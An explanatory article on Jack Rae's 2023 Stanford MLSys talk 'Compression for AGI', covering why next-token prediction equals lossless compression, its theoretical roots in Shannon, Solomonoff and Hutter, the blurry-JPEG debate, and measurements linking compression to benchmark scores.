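# Jack Rae's "Compression for AGI" talk (Stanford MLSys Seminar, 2023)

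## The February 2023 talk and the idea behind it

"Compression for AGI" is a talk that Jack Rae, then a team lead at the AI company OpenAI, gave to the Stanford MLSys Seminar on 27 February 2023. Rae argued that training a language model to predict the next piece of a text amounts to compressing that text without losing any of it, and that better compression is a principled route to artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is a system that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can.

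The argument combines a theorem, a measurement, and a hypothesis. The theorem is that prediction and compression are equivalent, in the sense that any good predictor yields a good compressor and vice versa. The measurement is that large language models compress text very well. The hypothesis is that better compression leads to general intelligence, which a person can doubt while accepting the other two claims.

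The Stanford MLSys Seminar is a livestreamed series about the hardware and software used to train and run machine learning models. In early 2023 it partnered with a Stanford course, CS 324, on lectures about foundation models, which are large models trained once on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Most of the talks were on practical subjects. The week before Rae's talk, Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain spoke about how an attacker could poison a web-scale training set. Two days after it, Susan Zhang of Meta described the difficulties of training a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Dan Fu (2023), in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, announced Rae's talk as episode 76, from 3:30 to 4:20 pm Pacific time on Monday, 27 February. It was already Tuesday in East Asia, which is presumably why the Chinese-language blogger 泡芙的元宇宙, who explained the talk for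 a general audience, dates it to 28 February.

Rae had come to OpenAI after eight years at DeepMind, where he led the research group for large language models. According to the seminar's notice, the group's work included Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that halved the gap to human-level performance on a suite of exams; RETRO, a model that retrieves stored text to help it predict; and the Chinchilla scaling laws. Those laws came out of the finding that the large models of the day were considerably under-trained, having seen too little text for their size. The work won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2022, one of the field's main conferences. Before all this, Rae had worked on neural networks with large external memories, according to AI Engineer's speaker profile, *Jack Rae*. He later led the "thinking" work on Google DeepMind's Gemini models and then moved to Meta. Someone with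 that record has a plain reason to care about loss, the score that training pushes down, because a scaling law is a formula for loss that a laboratory uses to decide how big a model to build before paying for it.

### Tokens, loss and two sorts of compression

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model might split "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful". According to *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text*, a token covers about four times as much text as a byte. A byte holds one ordinary English letter, so a token is roughly four letters long.

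Next-token prediction means training a model to give a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. After "Did you sleep well last", a trained model puts most of its probability on "night", a little on "week" and almost none on "giraffe". Training scores these probabilities against the token that actually comes next.

The score is the loss, which is the average of −log *p* over the tokens that actually occurred, where *p* is the probability the model gave each one. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gave "night" a probability of 1/2 and the text continued with "night", the loss on that token is 1 bit. If the text had instead continued with "week", which the model gave a probability of 1/16, the loss would have been 4 bits. The loss on a token is zero if the model gave it a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches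 0.

The Chinchilla work gave engineers a way to plan with this number. Jian Li, in *Understanding the Behaviors of LLMs*, a set of lecture slides from Tsinghua University, lists the constants of its formula, which has the form

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410. The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, while E stays the same. E estimates the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. The formula uses natural logarithms, so 1.69 is about 2.4 bits per token. "The path to optimal compression" in Rae's abstract can be pictured roughly as lowering the loss towards E.

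Compression means encoding data in fewer bits. It is lossless if the receiver can recover the original exactly. In *The Hutter Prize*, a podcast episode, Adam Gordon Bell gives the example of a "No!" with 24 o's, which is 26 characters long. A program that replaces each run of a character with a count and the character stores it in 6 bytes, which can be expanded back into the original. Bell describes a compression method as a sort of bet on the patterns that the data will contain. This program relies on runs of the same character, so it turns the 12 characters of "hahahahahaha", where no letter follows itself, into 24 bytes.

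Rae's argument concerns lossless compression throughout. Lossy compression, by contrast, discards some of the data, so only an approximation can be recovered. Henry Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the example of a phone photograph that would take about 25 megabytes with every pixel written out but takes about 3 as a JPEG. Most people can't see the difference, but nobody can rebuild the original from the JPEG.

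### A hypothesis "formed over 70 years ago"

In the abstract, Rae described foundation models as "beginning to validate" an old hypothesis, that statistical models which compress their source data better thereby learn more fundamental and general capabilities from it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes a stronger claim to Rae, that the ability to compress is a synonym of intelligence and not just a correlate of it. The abstract's claim that better compression leads to broader ability can be tested by measuring both, but no experiment could separate compression from intelligence if the two words meant the same thing.

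The abstract doesn't name anyone in connection with "over 70 years ago", but the date fits Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and his 1951 paper "Prediction and Entropy of Printed English". Shannon treated English as a random process in which each letter has some probability given the letters before it, and he wanted to know how much information a letter carries. He measured this with a game in which a person sees the start of a passage and guesses the next letter until they get it right, then moves on to the following one. The experimenter records the number of guesses for each letter. Because English is so predictable, many of these numbers are ones, and the list takes few bits to store. A second person who guessed in exactly the same way could turn the list back into the passage, so the guesser's predictions compress the text, as a language model's can.

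Ray Solomonoff, one of the ten original invitees to the Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name, asked what an ideal predictor would do in that place. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* traces the whole idea to his work of the early 1960s, which would make it somewhat younger than Rae's figure; the theory appeared in print in 1964. It goes like this. Take every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far, and treat each as a possible explanation. Give a program that is ℓ bits long the weight 2^−ℓ, so that, as *A theory of incremental compression* (2019) explains, every additional bit halves an explanation's prior probability. Write m(x) for the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x. The probability that y comes next is then

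P(y | x) = m(xy) / m(x)

Suppose the data so far is "abababab". A very short program prints "ab" forever. Another prints "ab" four times and then switches to something else, so it needs extra bits to specify when to switch and to what. If those instructions take 20 bits, the second program gets about a millionth of the weight of the first, and the method predicts that the pattern will continue. Solomonoff's method converges quickly on the true source of the data and in the limit predicts with the least possible loss. No computer can run it, however, because it requires a search through all programs, including those that never stop.

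The length of the shortest program that prints a string is its Kolmogorov complexity, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. One of Li's examples shows why people connect this quantity with understanding. The digits 31415926535… appear random if you only count how often digits and pairs of digits occur, but a short program can print them because they are the digits of π. Compressing them well requires identifying them as such. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. A compressor that shortens real data by much more than this must be using some structure in the data, though that structure could be as shallow as a run of o's.

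In 1978 Jorma Rissanen turned the same line of thought into a usable rule, the minimum description length principle. It holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to state the explanation and to encode the data given that explanation. The rule penalises both a long list of special cases, which takes many bits to state, and an empty theory, which does nothing to shorten the data.

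Marcus Hutter then connected prediction with action in AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's predictor to forecast the results of each possible action and picks the one with the highest expected total reward. If general intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, AIXI is maximally intelligent by several formal criteria, and *A theory of incremental compression* concludes that this formally ties the problem of AGI to efficient data compression. But even in this theory, the one most favourable to Rae, an ideal compressor is only part of an intelligent agent. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) counts Solomonoff induction as one of AIXI's two key ingredients. The other is choosing actions for reward, which requires a goal that compression doesn't supply.

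In 2006 Hutter funded a prize for losslessly compressing a file of Wikipedia text. Bell quotes its stated aim, which is to encourage intelligent compressors "as a path to AGI". The rationale is that intelligence is a slippery concept, while "file sizes are hard numbers". *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) names the prize as the original inspiration for its attempt to approximate the best possible compressor with a neural network.

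Little in the idea itself was new by 2023. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) traces the use of language models as compressors to the literature on text compression, and cites Rae for the recent step of using it to interpret pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training. The models, however, had changed. Solomonoff's ideal predictor can't run on any machine, and zip programs aren't intelligent. Rae claimed that language models with up to hundreds of billions of parameters had become the best lossless compressors in existence and were also showing general abilities, so the old hypothesis could be tested on them.

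### The course of the talk

The details of what Rae said come from his abstract and from written accounts by people who watched the talk; the order of the middle part is less certain than the rest. He began with the fundamentals of compression. The account by 泡芙的元宇宙 starts with generalisation, the step from data a system has seen to data it hasn't, and uses the example of a program that translates English into Chinese. If the program looks up whole phrases in an enormous dictionary, it has the worst possible understanding of translation, because it fails on any phrase the dictionary lacks. Reducing the dictionary to rules of grammar and a basic vocabulary makes the program smaller and lets it translate more. Reducing it to its minimum description length gives the program the best possible understanding of the task.

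The example favours the argument a little, because a few rules can cover grammar. Li separates grammar from factual knowledge, which is huge and keeps growing, so no model of fixed size can capture it. Someone who has never read where a novelist was born can't work it out from any set of rules. The dictionary example shows why short descriptions generalise when the subject has short rules, but it doesn't show how much of the world has such rules.

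Rae also addressed an obvious objection, that a model with several hundred billion parameters is hardly a short description of anything. He used a thought experiment about sending data over a very expensive link, in which the sender never transmits the parameters. This led him to a measure of compression that anyone training a model can read off a chart, the area under the training loss curve. He also responded to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who earlier that month had compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. According to the abstract, Rae planned to spend the rest of the talk on the "emergent capabilities and persistent limitations" that one may expect as models compress better.

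## Why predicting the next token is lossless compression

Rae's thought experiment shows how a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can take part in a short description. In the version that 泡芙的元宇宙 gives, someone in a distant galaxy has to send a large body of text to Earth. Bandwidth is precious, so the message should be as short as possible, but the receiver must recover the text exactly. The sender has a program that trains a language model and produces the same network every time it runs. They proceed as follows:

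1. The sender transmits the program. It contains the design of the network, the rule for updating it, and a random seed, which is a number that fixes every "random" choice the program makes. Sender and receiver both run it and now hold identical untrained models.
2. The sender's model gives a probability to every possible next token. The sender uses these probabilities to encode the token that actually comes next, and transmits the resulting bits.
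3. The receiver's model gives the same probabilities, so the receiver can decode the bits and recover the token.
4. Both sides train their models on that token. The two models change in exactly the same way, so they stay identical.
5. Sender and receiver repeat steps 2 to 4 until the text runs out.

At the end the receiver has the whole text. The receiver also has a fully trained model, although nobody transmitted its weights (another word for its parameters). The length of the message in bits is

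|D| = Σ_t −log₂ P_t(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1}) + |f|

Here x_t is the t-th token, P_t is the model's probabilities after training on all the earlier tokens, and |f| is the length of the training program. 泡芙的元宇宙 puts the program at between 100 kilobytes and 1 megabyte. At the Chinchilla floor of about 2.4 bits per token, a trillion tokens take up about 300 gigabytes, so a one-megabyte program adds about 0.0003% to the message. The program for a model with 100 billion parameters is hardly longer than the program for one with 100 million, because the number of parameters is a setting in the code.

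Each term of the sum is the loss on one token. A chart of training loss plots this quantity against the number of tokens seen, so the area under the curve is the sum of the losses. Measured in bits, this area is the compressed size of the text, not counting the program. A model that learns faster, or ends at a lower loss, has a smaller area under its curve, and one can compare the published curves of Meta's LLaMA models in this way.

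Training losses count towards the compressed size only if the program measures each one before the model trains on that text. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call this a central detail of the scheme in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. If a laboratory goes over the same text twice, the losses from the second pass don't belong in the sum, because the receiver already has the text. A low loss on the second pass could just mean that the model has memorised it.

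The scheme works on real machines. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, cite compressors that train a network on the file they are compressing and that achieved state-of-the-art results. They didn't do this with their own large models, because the receiver has to repeat the whole training run to read the message. The sender and receiver also have to compute exactly the same probabilities, because even a rounding difference can make the receiver decode a wrong token, train on it, and get everything after it wrong.

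### Turning probabilities into bits

Suppose a text has three tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of eight. Blind guessing gives every token a probability of 1/8, so encoding each one takes 3 bits. The table compares this with two models and shows the probability each model gave to the token that actually occurred.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) | 9 bits |
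| A model | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) | 6 bits |
| A better model | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/4 (2 bits) | 4 bits |

Arithmetic coding turns these ideal lengths into a string of bits by representing the whole text as one number between 0 and 1. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the eight tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In the six-bit case, the first token gets half of the interval, say from 0 to 1/2. The sender keeps that half and divides it again using the model's new probabilities. The second token gets a quarter of it, say from 1/4 to 3/8. The third gets an eighth of that, say from 17/64 to 18/64.

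The final interval is 1/64 wide, which is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8. In binary, 17/64 is 0.010001, and every number that begins with those six digits lies inside the interval, so the sender transmits 010001. The receiver sees that 17/64 lies between 0 and 1/2, which identifies the first token. After training on that token, the receiver's model divides that half exactly as the sender's did, and 17/64 falls in the second token's part. The receiver decodes the third token the same way. With the better model, the final interval is 1/16 wide, and four digits are enough to identify it.

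Ideal code lengths are rarely whole numbers of bits. A token with a probability of 0.9 has an ideal length of 0.15 bits, but a token with a separate code needs at least one whole bit. 泡芙的元宇宙 describes the sender as converting each token into a separate binary fraction, which would waste most of a bit whenever the model was confident. Encoding the whole text as a single interval avoids this, so ten such tokens in a row take only about 1.5 bits in total. According to Delétang and colleagues, the code for a whole sequence is less than two bits longer than the ideal, and rounding in ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic adds a negligible amount.

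The sender can start transmitting before reaching the end of the text. Delétang and colleagues use the string "AIXI" as an example. Their model gives the first letter the interval from 0 to 0.45, which lies entirely in the lower half, so the encoder can already send a 0. The next letter narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36. This still spans 1/4, the midpoint of the lower half, so the encoder needs more letters before it can send the second bit.

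We can also use a compressor to predict the next token. To find the probability of a candidate token, we compress the text so far, then compress it again with the candidate added. If the file grows by k bits, we give the candidate a probability of 2^−k, so a token that adds three bits gets 1/8. We then rescale the probabilities if they don't add up to 1. Delétang and colleagues use this method to generate data with gzip, a file compressor. Training a language model in the usual way therefore also trains a compressor, however well or badly the model predicts.

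### Why the weights don't count

Leaving out the weights can look like a trick, because they can take far more bits than the data being sent. Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured this in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. In their setting, Alice and Bob both have the same 50,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels, each of which is one of ten classes. If she treats every class as equally likely, the labels take 166,000 bits. If she trains a network and sends Bob its weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers, the weights alone take more than 428 million bits, over 2,500 times as many. Methods for shrinking networks to fit on phones still leave more than 14 million bits.

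Alice and Bob need far fewer bits with online coding, the method in Rae's thought experiment. They start from the same seed, Alice sends the labels in blocks, and both retrain on everything sent so far before the next block. This took 45,300 bits, 27% of what blind guessing needs, with a network that classified 93% of new photographs correctly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it took only 2% of the bits blind guessing needs. Blier and Ollivier concluded that having many parameters does not prevent a model from compressing data.

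Online coding still takes bits to convey the model. Bob ends up with the trained network, but Alice has to send extra bits early on, when the network's predictions are bad. One of the networks was predicting each new label better than blind guessing after 1,000 photographs, but it took 5,000 to make up for the extra bits used at the start. Blier and Ollivier reduced this overhead by switching between models during the transmission. Similarly, the high loss at the start of a language model's training counts toward the total length of the compressed data.

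Memorising earlier labels also doesn't shorten an online code, because each label is new to the network when it is encoded. A network can learn completely random labels with 100% accuracy if it sees them often enough, but Blier and Ollivier prove that almost no set of random labels can be encoded in far fewer bits than blind guessing needs, whatever the method.

This method can't make a trained model an efficient way to send one small file, because the receiver needs the model's weights first. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes.

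### "Lossless" and the blurry JPEG

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, *New Yorker*, 9 February 2023) had described language models as lossy compressors. The essay opens with a Xerox photocopier that copied the floor plan of a house. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled them all 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored one image for several patches that looked alike. Chiang then imagines saving the text of the Web on a server with room for 1% of it, which would keep the gist of most pages but lose their wording. On this view, ChatGPT's fabrications are compression artefacts, and they are hard to spot because, like the wrong room sizes, they are legible.

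According to 泡芙的元宇宙's account of the talk, a language model is a lossless compression of its training data in a provable sense, while Chiang's "lossy" is a literary analogy. But 泡芙的元宇宙 also acknowledges that the weights are roughly a lossy compression of the data, and says that this is why ChatGPT names the wrong home city for the novelist Liu Cixin.

Rae was describing the training program and the string of bits, which together regenerate the text exactly, while Chiang was describing the finished weights, which can't do this alone. If a model's loss on some text is 2 bits per token, recovering the text with the weights also requires an average of 2 bits per token from the string. A company that releases a chatbot keeps the weights and never produces the string. Chiang's description is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answer, and Rae's is relevant to what training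 rewards.

Any model gives a lossless code, because the arithmetic coder uses extra bits to correct whatever the model gets wrong. Even blind guessing is lossless, though it takes 9 bits in the example above. Rae's argument also depends on the code being short.

In Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow preferred to compare ChatGPT to orange juice concentrate. An existing encyclopedia article is a random pick from the many good articles that could be written on its topic. Training removes this randomness, as a factory removes water to make concentrate, and generating text adds some back. Formally, the goal is a short program p that describes a set of m possible articles, such that |p| + log m is about the length of the shortest program for the actual article. In Rae's scheme, the weights roughly correspond to p, and the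 message contains the log m bits that identify the actual article. ChatGPT doesn't need those bits because it doesn't have to reproduce a particular article.

Kyunghyun Cho, in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, agreed with Chiang in calling language models lossy but drew a more favorable conclusion. In Cho's view, both a JPEG and a language model replace the true distribution of images or texts with a simpler one that doesn't quite match it. The simpler distribution can give a high probability to something that never occurred in the data. People call this hallucination when they dislike the result, but it also lets a model write a good sentence that nobody has written before. Conklin and colleagues have since developed the lossy view in a research paper.

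Chiang said the analogy would stop applying if models produced text as good as the text they learned from, so that companies wanted to train new models on it. In 2023 Chiang thought this would take a major breakthrough. By 2026 Finzi and colleagues treated it as established that synthetic data, much of it generated by models, improves the abilities of new ones. This counts against the picture of a photocopy that gets worse with each generation, though it doesn't make the weights lossless.

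### From a short code to generalisation

The argument so far shows only that training shortens a message. Rae next argues that a system with a short description of its data must have found rules that also hold for data it hasn't seen. 泡芙的元宇宙 illustrates this with John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and answers Chinese notes using a manual. A thin manual of rules covers more notes than a thick list of phrases, as with the translation program and its dictionary.

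Searle used the Chinese room to argue that following rules isn't the same as understanding, however good the answers are, and a shorter manual wouldn't have changed his mind. So the example supports a claim about generalisation but doesn't settle whether the system understands. Chiang's essay has a better example for Rae's purposes. The best way to compress a file with a million sums is probably to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator, which would also get every other sum right. Chiang objected that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, hadn't worked out these principles, since it got only 10% of five-digit sums right and seemed not to carry the 1. This was a failing of one early model that later models overcame.

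Minimum description length, which counts the manual as well as the corrections, doesn't apply straightforwardly to Rae's formula. In the Chinese room, the manual is the model, and a good one is thin. In the formula, the only thing counted besides the corrections is the training program, which is about equally long for every model, so models differ only in the sum of their losses. That sum is small if a model learns quickly, so Rae's argument needs a link between simple rules and fast learning. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) provide one in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, where they note that simpler models need less data before they generalise.

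Solomonoff's ideal predictor gives the step its mathematical backing. Let q be any predictor that a computer can run, and let its program be ℓ(q) bits long. Solomonoff's mixture S includes q with a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), so S gives any data x a probability of at least 2^−ℓ(q) × q(x). Taking logarithms, as Delétang and colleagues do, yields

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

Suppose the true source of the data is a program q of length ℓ(q) = 1,000 bits. Solomonoff's predictor then needs at most 1,000 bits more to encode the data than a predictor that knew the source from the start, however long the data is, so the excess per symbol shrinks towards zero as the data grows. For binary data, a standard inequality turns this into a limit on the prediction errors. Over an endless sequence, the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities have an expected total of at most about 0.35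 × ℓ(q), or 350 here.

A real language model has no such guarantee. The bound also applies to further data from the same source, which for a model trained on the Web means more of the Web. One can reasonably argue that this includes a great many tasks, since the Web contains proofs, programs and medical advice, but that is a claim about the Web and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Within a single source, compressing well is almost the same as generalising well. An online code is short only if the model accurately predicts tokens it has not yet been trained on. Blier and Ollivier attribute the efficiency of their code directly to the network's ability to generalise at each stage. Rae's inference from compression to generalisation becomes doubtful when the source changes.

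Elmoznino and colleagues extend the argument to in-context learning, in which a model with fixed weights picks up a new task from examples in its prompt. As the model reads the examples, its internal activations change, and these activations act as a small temporary model of the task. The loss on each example measures how well the temporary model predicts it from the earlier ones. The sum of these losses over the prompt is exactly the length of an online code for the examples, with the language model as the learner. Training on very many sequences with the next-token loss therefore favours weights that let the model learn quickly from its prompt. In the theory, this amounts to keeping both the temporary model's errors and its complexity low.

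The sequences must vary, because a learner that saw only one dataset could store it in its weights. The paper's experiments used small artificial tasks, such as fitting straight lines and breaking codes in the game Mastermind. They showed that current methods can underfit and can fail on new kinds of task, so in-context learning broadens what counts as "the same source" but does not remove the need for one.

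*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) directly tested the link between compression and generalisation. The researchers measured the length of the online code minus the code length the finished network would need for the same data. This difference is roughly the area between the loss curve and the final loss. They proved that, under certain conditions, the average difference is at least as large as the description length of the trained network, and that a short description limits the network's errors on a fixed test set. They also trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 99 on the harder CIFAR-100. Networks with a larger difference had a bigger gap between their performance on training data and on new data, with correlations above 0.9.

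The main condition is that the network fits its training data almost perfectly without simply storing it. Three networks failed this condition because they had learned too little. Large language models don't normally come close to fitting their training text perfectly, and Yang and colleagues leave them to future work.

Finzi and colleagues use the same area above the final loss to compare datasets, whereas Yang and colleagues compare networks on one dataset. Finzi and colleagues consider a large area good because they use it as a rough estimate of how much structure a model has learned. They say this estimate isn't rigorous, and give a slower method that is. In one experiment, they trained models on chess games written with the moves either before or after the final position. It is easy to work out the position from the moves but hard to do the reverse. With the position first, the models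 compressed the games less well but learned more structure. More generally, Finzi and colleagues report that reordering data can raise the loss and still improve performance on unfamiliar tasks. So a lower loss doesn't always go with broader ability, at least when the format of the data changes too.

They also find that the learnable structure in a typical dataset is orders of magnitude smaller than its random content. This structure includes spelling and grammar, so the part that involves reasoning could be even smaller. Suppose a worked solution to a maths problem is 1,000 tokens long and takes 2,400 bits to encode, and the answer is a single token. If learning to solve the problem raises the probability a model gives the right answer from 1/1,000 to 1/2, it saves about 9 bits, or 0.4% of the total. A model could save as much by getting slightly better at predicting commas. In Chiang's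 file of sums, by contrast, nearly all of the savings would come from knowing arithmetic.

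## What measurements show about compression and ability

### Compression ratios

Rae estimated in the talk that LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had released the same month, compresses its training text about 14-fold. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) provides most of the figures needed to check this, including the disk size of each part of the training text and how many times the model went over it. Multiplying each size by its number of passes and adding the results gives about 5.24 terabytes. Divided among 1.4 trillion tokens, that is 3.7 bytes, or 30 bits, per token. A 14-fold reduction therefore requires an average loss of 2.14 bits per token, or 1.48 in the natural-logarithm units used in training charts.

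The loss appears only as a curve, without printed values, and the average has to cover the whole curve, including the high losses at the start. An average of 1.6, for example, would give a ratio of 13, or 14 with the usual rule of thumb of 4 bytes per token instead of 3.7. Rae's figure is therefore plausible, but the difference between 13 and 14 is within rounding error.

Repeated training text also raises the ratio if the model memorized some of it. The model trained on Wikipedia 2.45 times and the books 2.23 times, and altogether about 12% of its training text was repeated. This can't explain much of the result, because even if the model had predicted every repeated token perfectly, leaving out the repeats would only lower the ratio from 14 to 12.4.

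The natural comparison is with the Hutter Prize. At the time of the talk, Artemiy Margaritov held the record, with a compression ratio of 8.67 from May 2021. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll raised it to 9.03 in September 2024, according to the prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. But the prize entrants' task is very different from LLaMA's. They compress one gigabyte of English Wikipedia from 2006, including the markup. LLaMA's text is about 5,000 times as long and mostly web pages, so bad early predictions affect its overall ratio much less. A prize entry must also finish in about 50 hours with less than 10 gigabytes of memory, while Meta trained its largest LLaMA model for about 21 days on 2,048 graphics chips, or about a million chip-hours.

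A fairer comparison would use the same file, and the prize's rules allow Rae's method. The prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, explains that the size of the decompressor counts because an entrant could otherwise hide the file inside it. A network with trained weights is therefore too large to win, but an entrant can supply an untrained network that learns as it decodes, as in Rae's thought experiment. Large transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have reached record code lengths on the prize file in this way, and would win if they were fast enough. One of them, Fabrice Bellard's nncp, has 56 million parameters and ran on a single graphics chip. It compressed the file further than CMIX, the program that recent prize winners built on. This is better evidence for Rae than the comparison of 14 with 8.67, because both programs compressed the same gigabyte.

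Delétang and colleagues instead tested already trained models on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and audiobook speech. The language models received all the data in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better. For the conventional programs, it shows the better result from compressing the whole gigabyte at once or in the same small pieces.

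| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 68.6% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 (used in 7zip) | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| FLAC (for sound) | 88.9% | 60.9% | 30.3% | 88.9% |
| Small transformer, Wikipedia only | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 1,408.9% |
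| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which don't match its table of results. Chinchilla beats PNG and FLAC on either set of figures, although it was trained on text. It does this through in-context learning, adapting to the regularities in each piece of data as it processes it. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and speech. So something about the larger models' size or broader training helped them compress a completely different kind of data, which is roughly what Rae's hypothesis predicts.

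However, PNG and FLAC were not very strong baselines. LZMA2, which isn't specialised for images or sound, beat both. The text result is also less impressive than it looks, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia.

The last column includes the model's weights in the compressed size. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a gigabyte of text "compresses" to 140 times its original size. Rae can leave the weights out only because, in his scheme, the receiver rebuilds them while decoding the training text. Chinchilla saves about 15 bytes more than LZMA2 on every 100 bytes of Wikipedia, so it would need to compress nearly a terabyte of similar text to make up for its weights.

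Whether the weights are counted in the compressed size matters much less for LLaMA's own training text. The largest model's weights take up about 130 gigabytes, and the text compressed 14-fold takes up about 375, so sending both would still be a tenfold reduction.

*Lossless data compression by large models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2025) reported larger gains with a system called LMCompress. LMCompress doubled the compression ratios of JPEG-XL for images, FLAC for sound and H.264 for video, and quadrupled that of bz2 for text. JPEG-XL is a much newer format than PNG, which Delétang and colleagues used, so the image comparison is a harder test. For text, bz2 is a weak baseline by the standards of the Hutter Prize.

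In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, Gwern (2026) argues that counting a model's size as part of the compressed total now excludes the kind of model that has driven progress in AI. If one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves an extra 0.01 bits per byte of text, it has to compress 800 terabytes to make up for its extra size, and the prize file is one gigabyte. Gwern would stop counting model size. To prevent cheating, the organisers would instead freeze each entry and test it on later edits to Wikipedia, with a fixed limit on computing power. Entrants would see the current champion's predictions and score only for the bits they save beyond those, so a copy of the champion would score zero. Like online coding, this scheme gives no credit for memorisation.

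### Compression and test scores

The Hutter Prize FAQ gives an example of how compression could require some understanding. A Wikipedia article on web documents states how many types of character reference there are and then names them. If the number is blanked out, a reader has to count the types to fill in "two". But a compressor can also save bits in shallower ways, so we need separate measurements to find out whether better compressors are more able.

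Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, made this measurement on 31 public language models and 12 benchmarks. They paired each of three areas of ability with recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen:

- For knowledge and common sense, they used 131 million characters of web pages and five benchmarks, including the exam questions of MMLU.
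- For coding, they used 98 million characters from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and three benchmarks of Python programming.
- For mathematics, they used 101 million characters of research papers and four benchmarks, from school word problems to competition questions.

"Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly" measured compression in bits per character, because models divide text into tokens differently and bits per token wouldn't be comparable. Every model had the same 1,900 tokens of context. In each of the three areas tested, the correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. Across all three together it was −0.93, and a straight line predicted a model's average score to within about 3 percentage points. Models with unusual architectures fell close to the same line.

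This is strong evidence that compression can be used to predict test scores, but weaker evidence that compression produces ability. A company that spends more on training usually gets a model that compresses and scores better, and the study compared finished models without varying one factor at a time. Many of the 31 models also belong to the same families, such as the four sizes of the original LLaMA, so they aren't independent cases. The reordering experiments by Finzi and colleagues also show that lower loss doesn't always come with greater ability.

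The correlation also depends on how well the text matches the ability being tested. Huang and colleagues found it was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. For MMLU, changing the text from web pages to textbooks strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93. Rae's hypothesis is about general capabilities, so evidence that a model's compression of one subject predicts its ability in another would have supported it more.

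Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted, and Huang and colleagues left them out of that fit. The models gave suspiciously high probabilities to even the least predictable words of benchmark questions, a sign that their training data had included those questions. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the −0.95 correlation for mathematics describes only the remaining models. The study also left out models too weak to do the tasks and chatbots that had been trained further after pretraining. Such chatbots no longer predict arbitrary text well, so their loss on web pages isn't a fair measure of what they can do.

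Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding part with newer models and at first found no clear correlation. One problem was that pretrained models often fail to give answers in a form that a benchmark can mark. StarCoder2-3B, for example, left 136 answers empty on one test, but only one after brief training on at most 4,995 examples of the expected format. Xuyang and colleagues gave all the models this training and widened the tests to include repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages. They measured compression on code from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024.

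The correlation returned, at −0.956, when the logarithm of the score replaced the score itself. On such a curve, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor. If one saving takes a model from 20% to 30%, the next takes it to 45%. The same saving would then add more points as models improve, at least until scores approach 100%. Xuyang and colleagues think earlier studies found a straight line because they covered only part of the curve.

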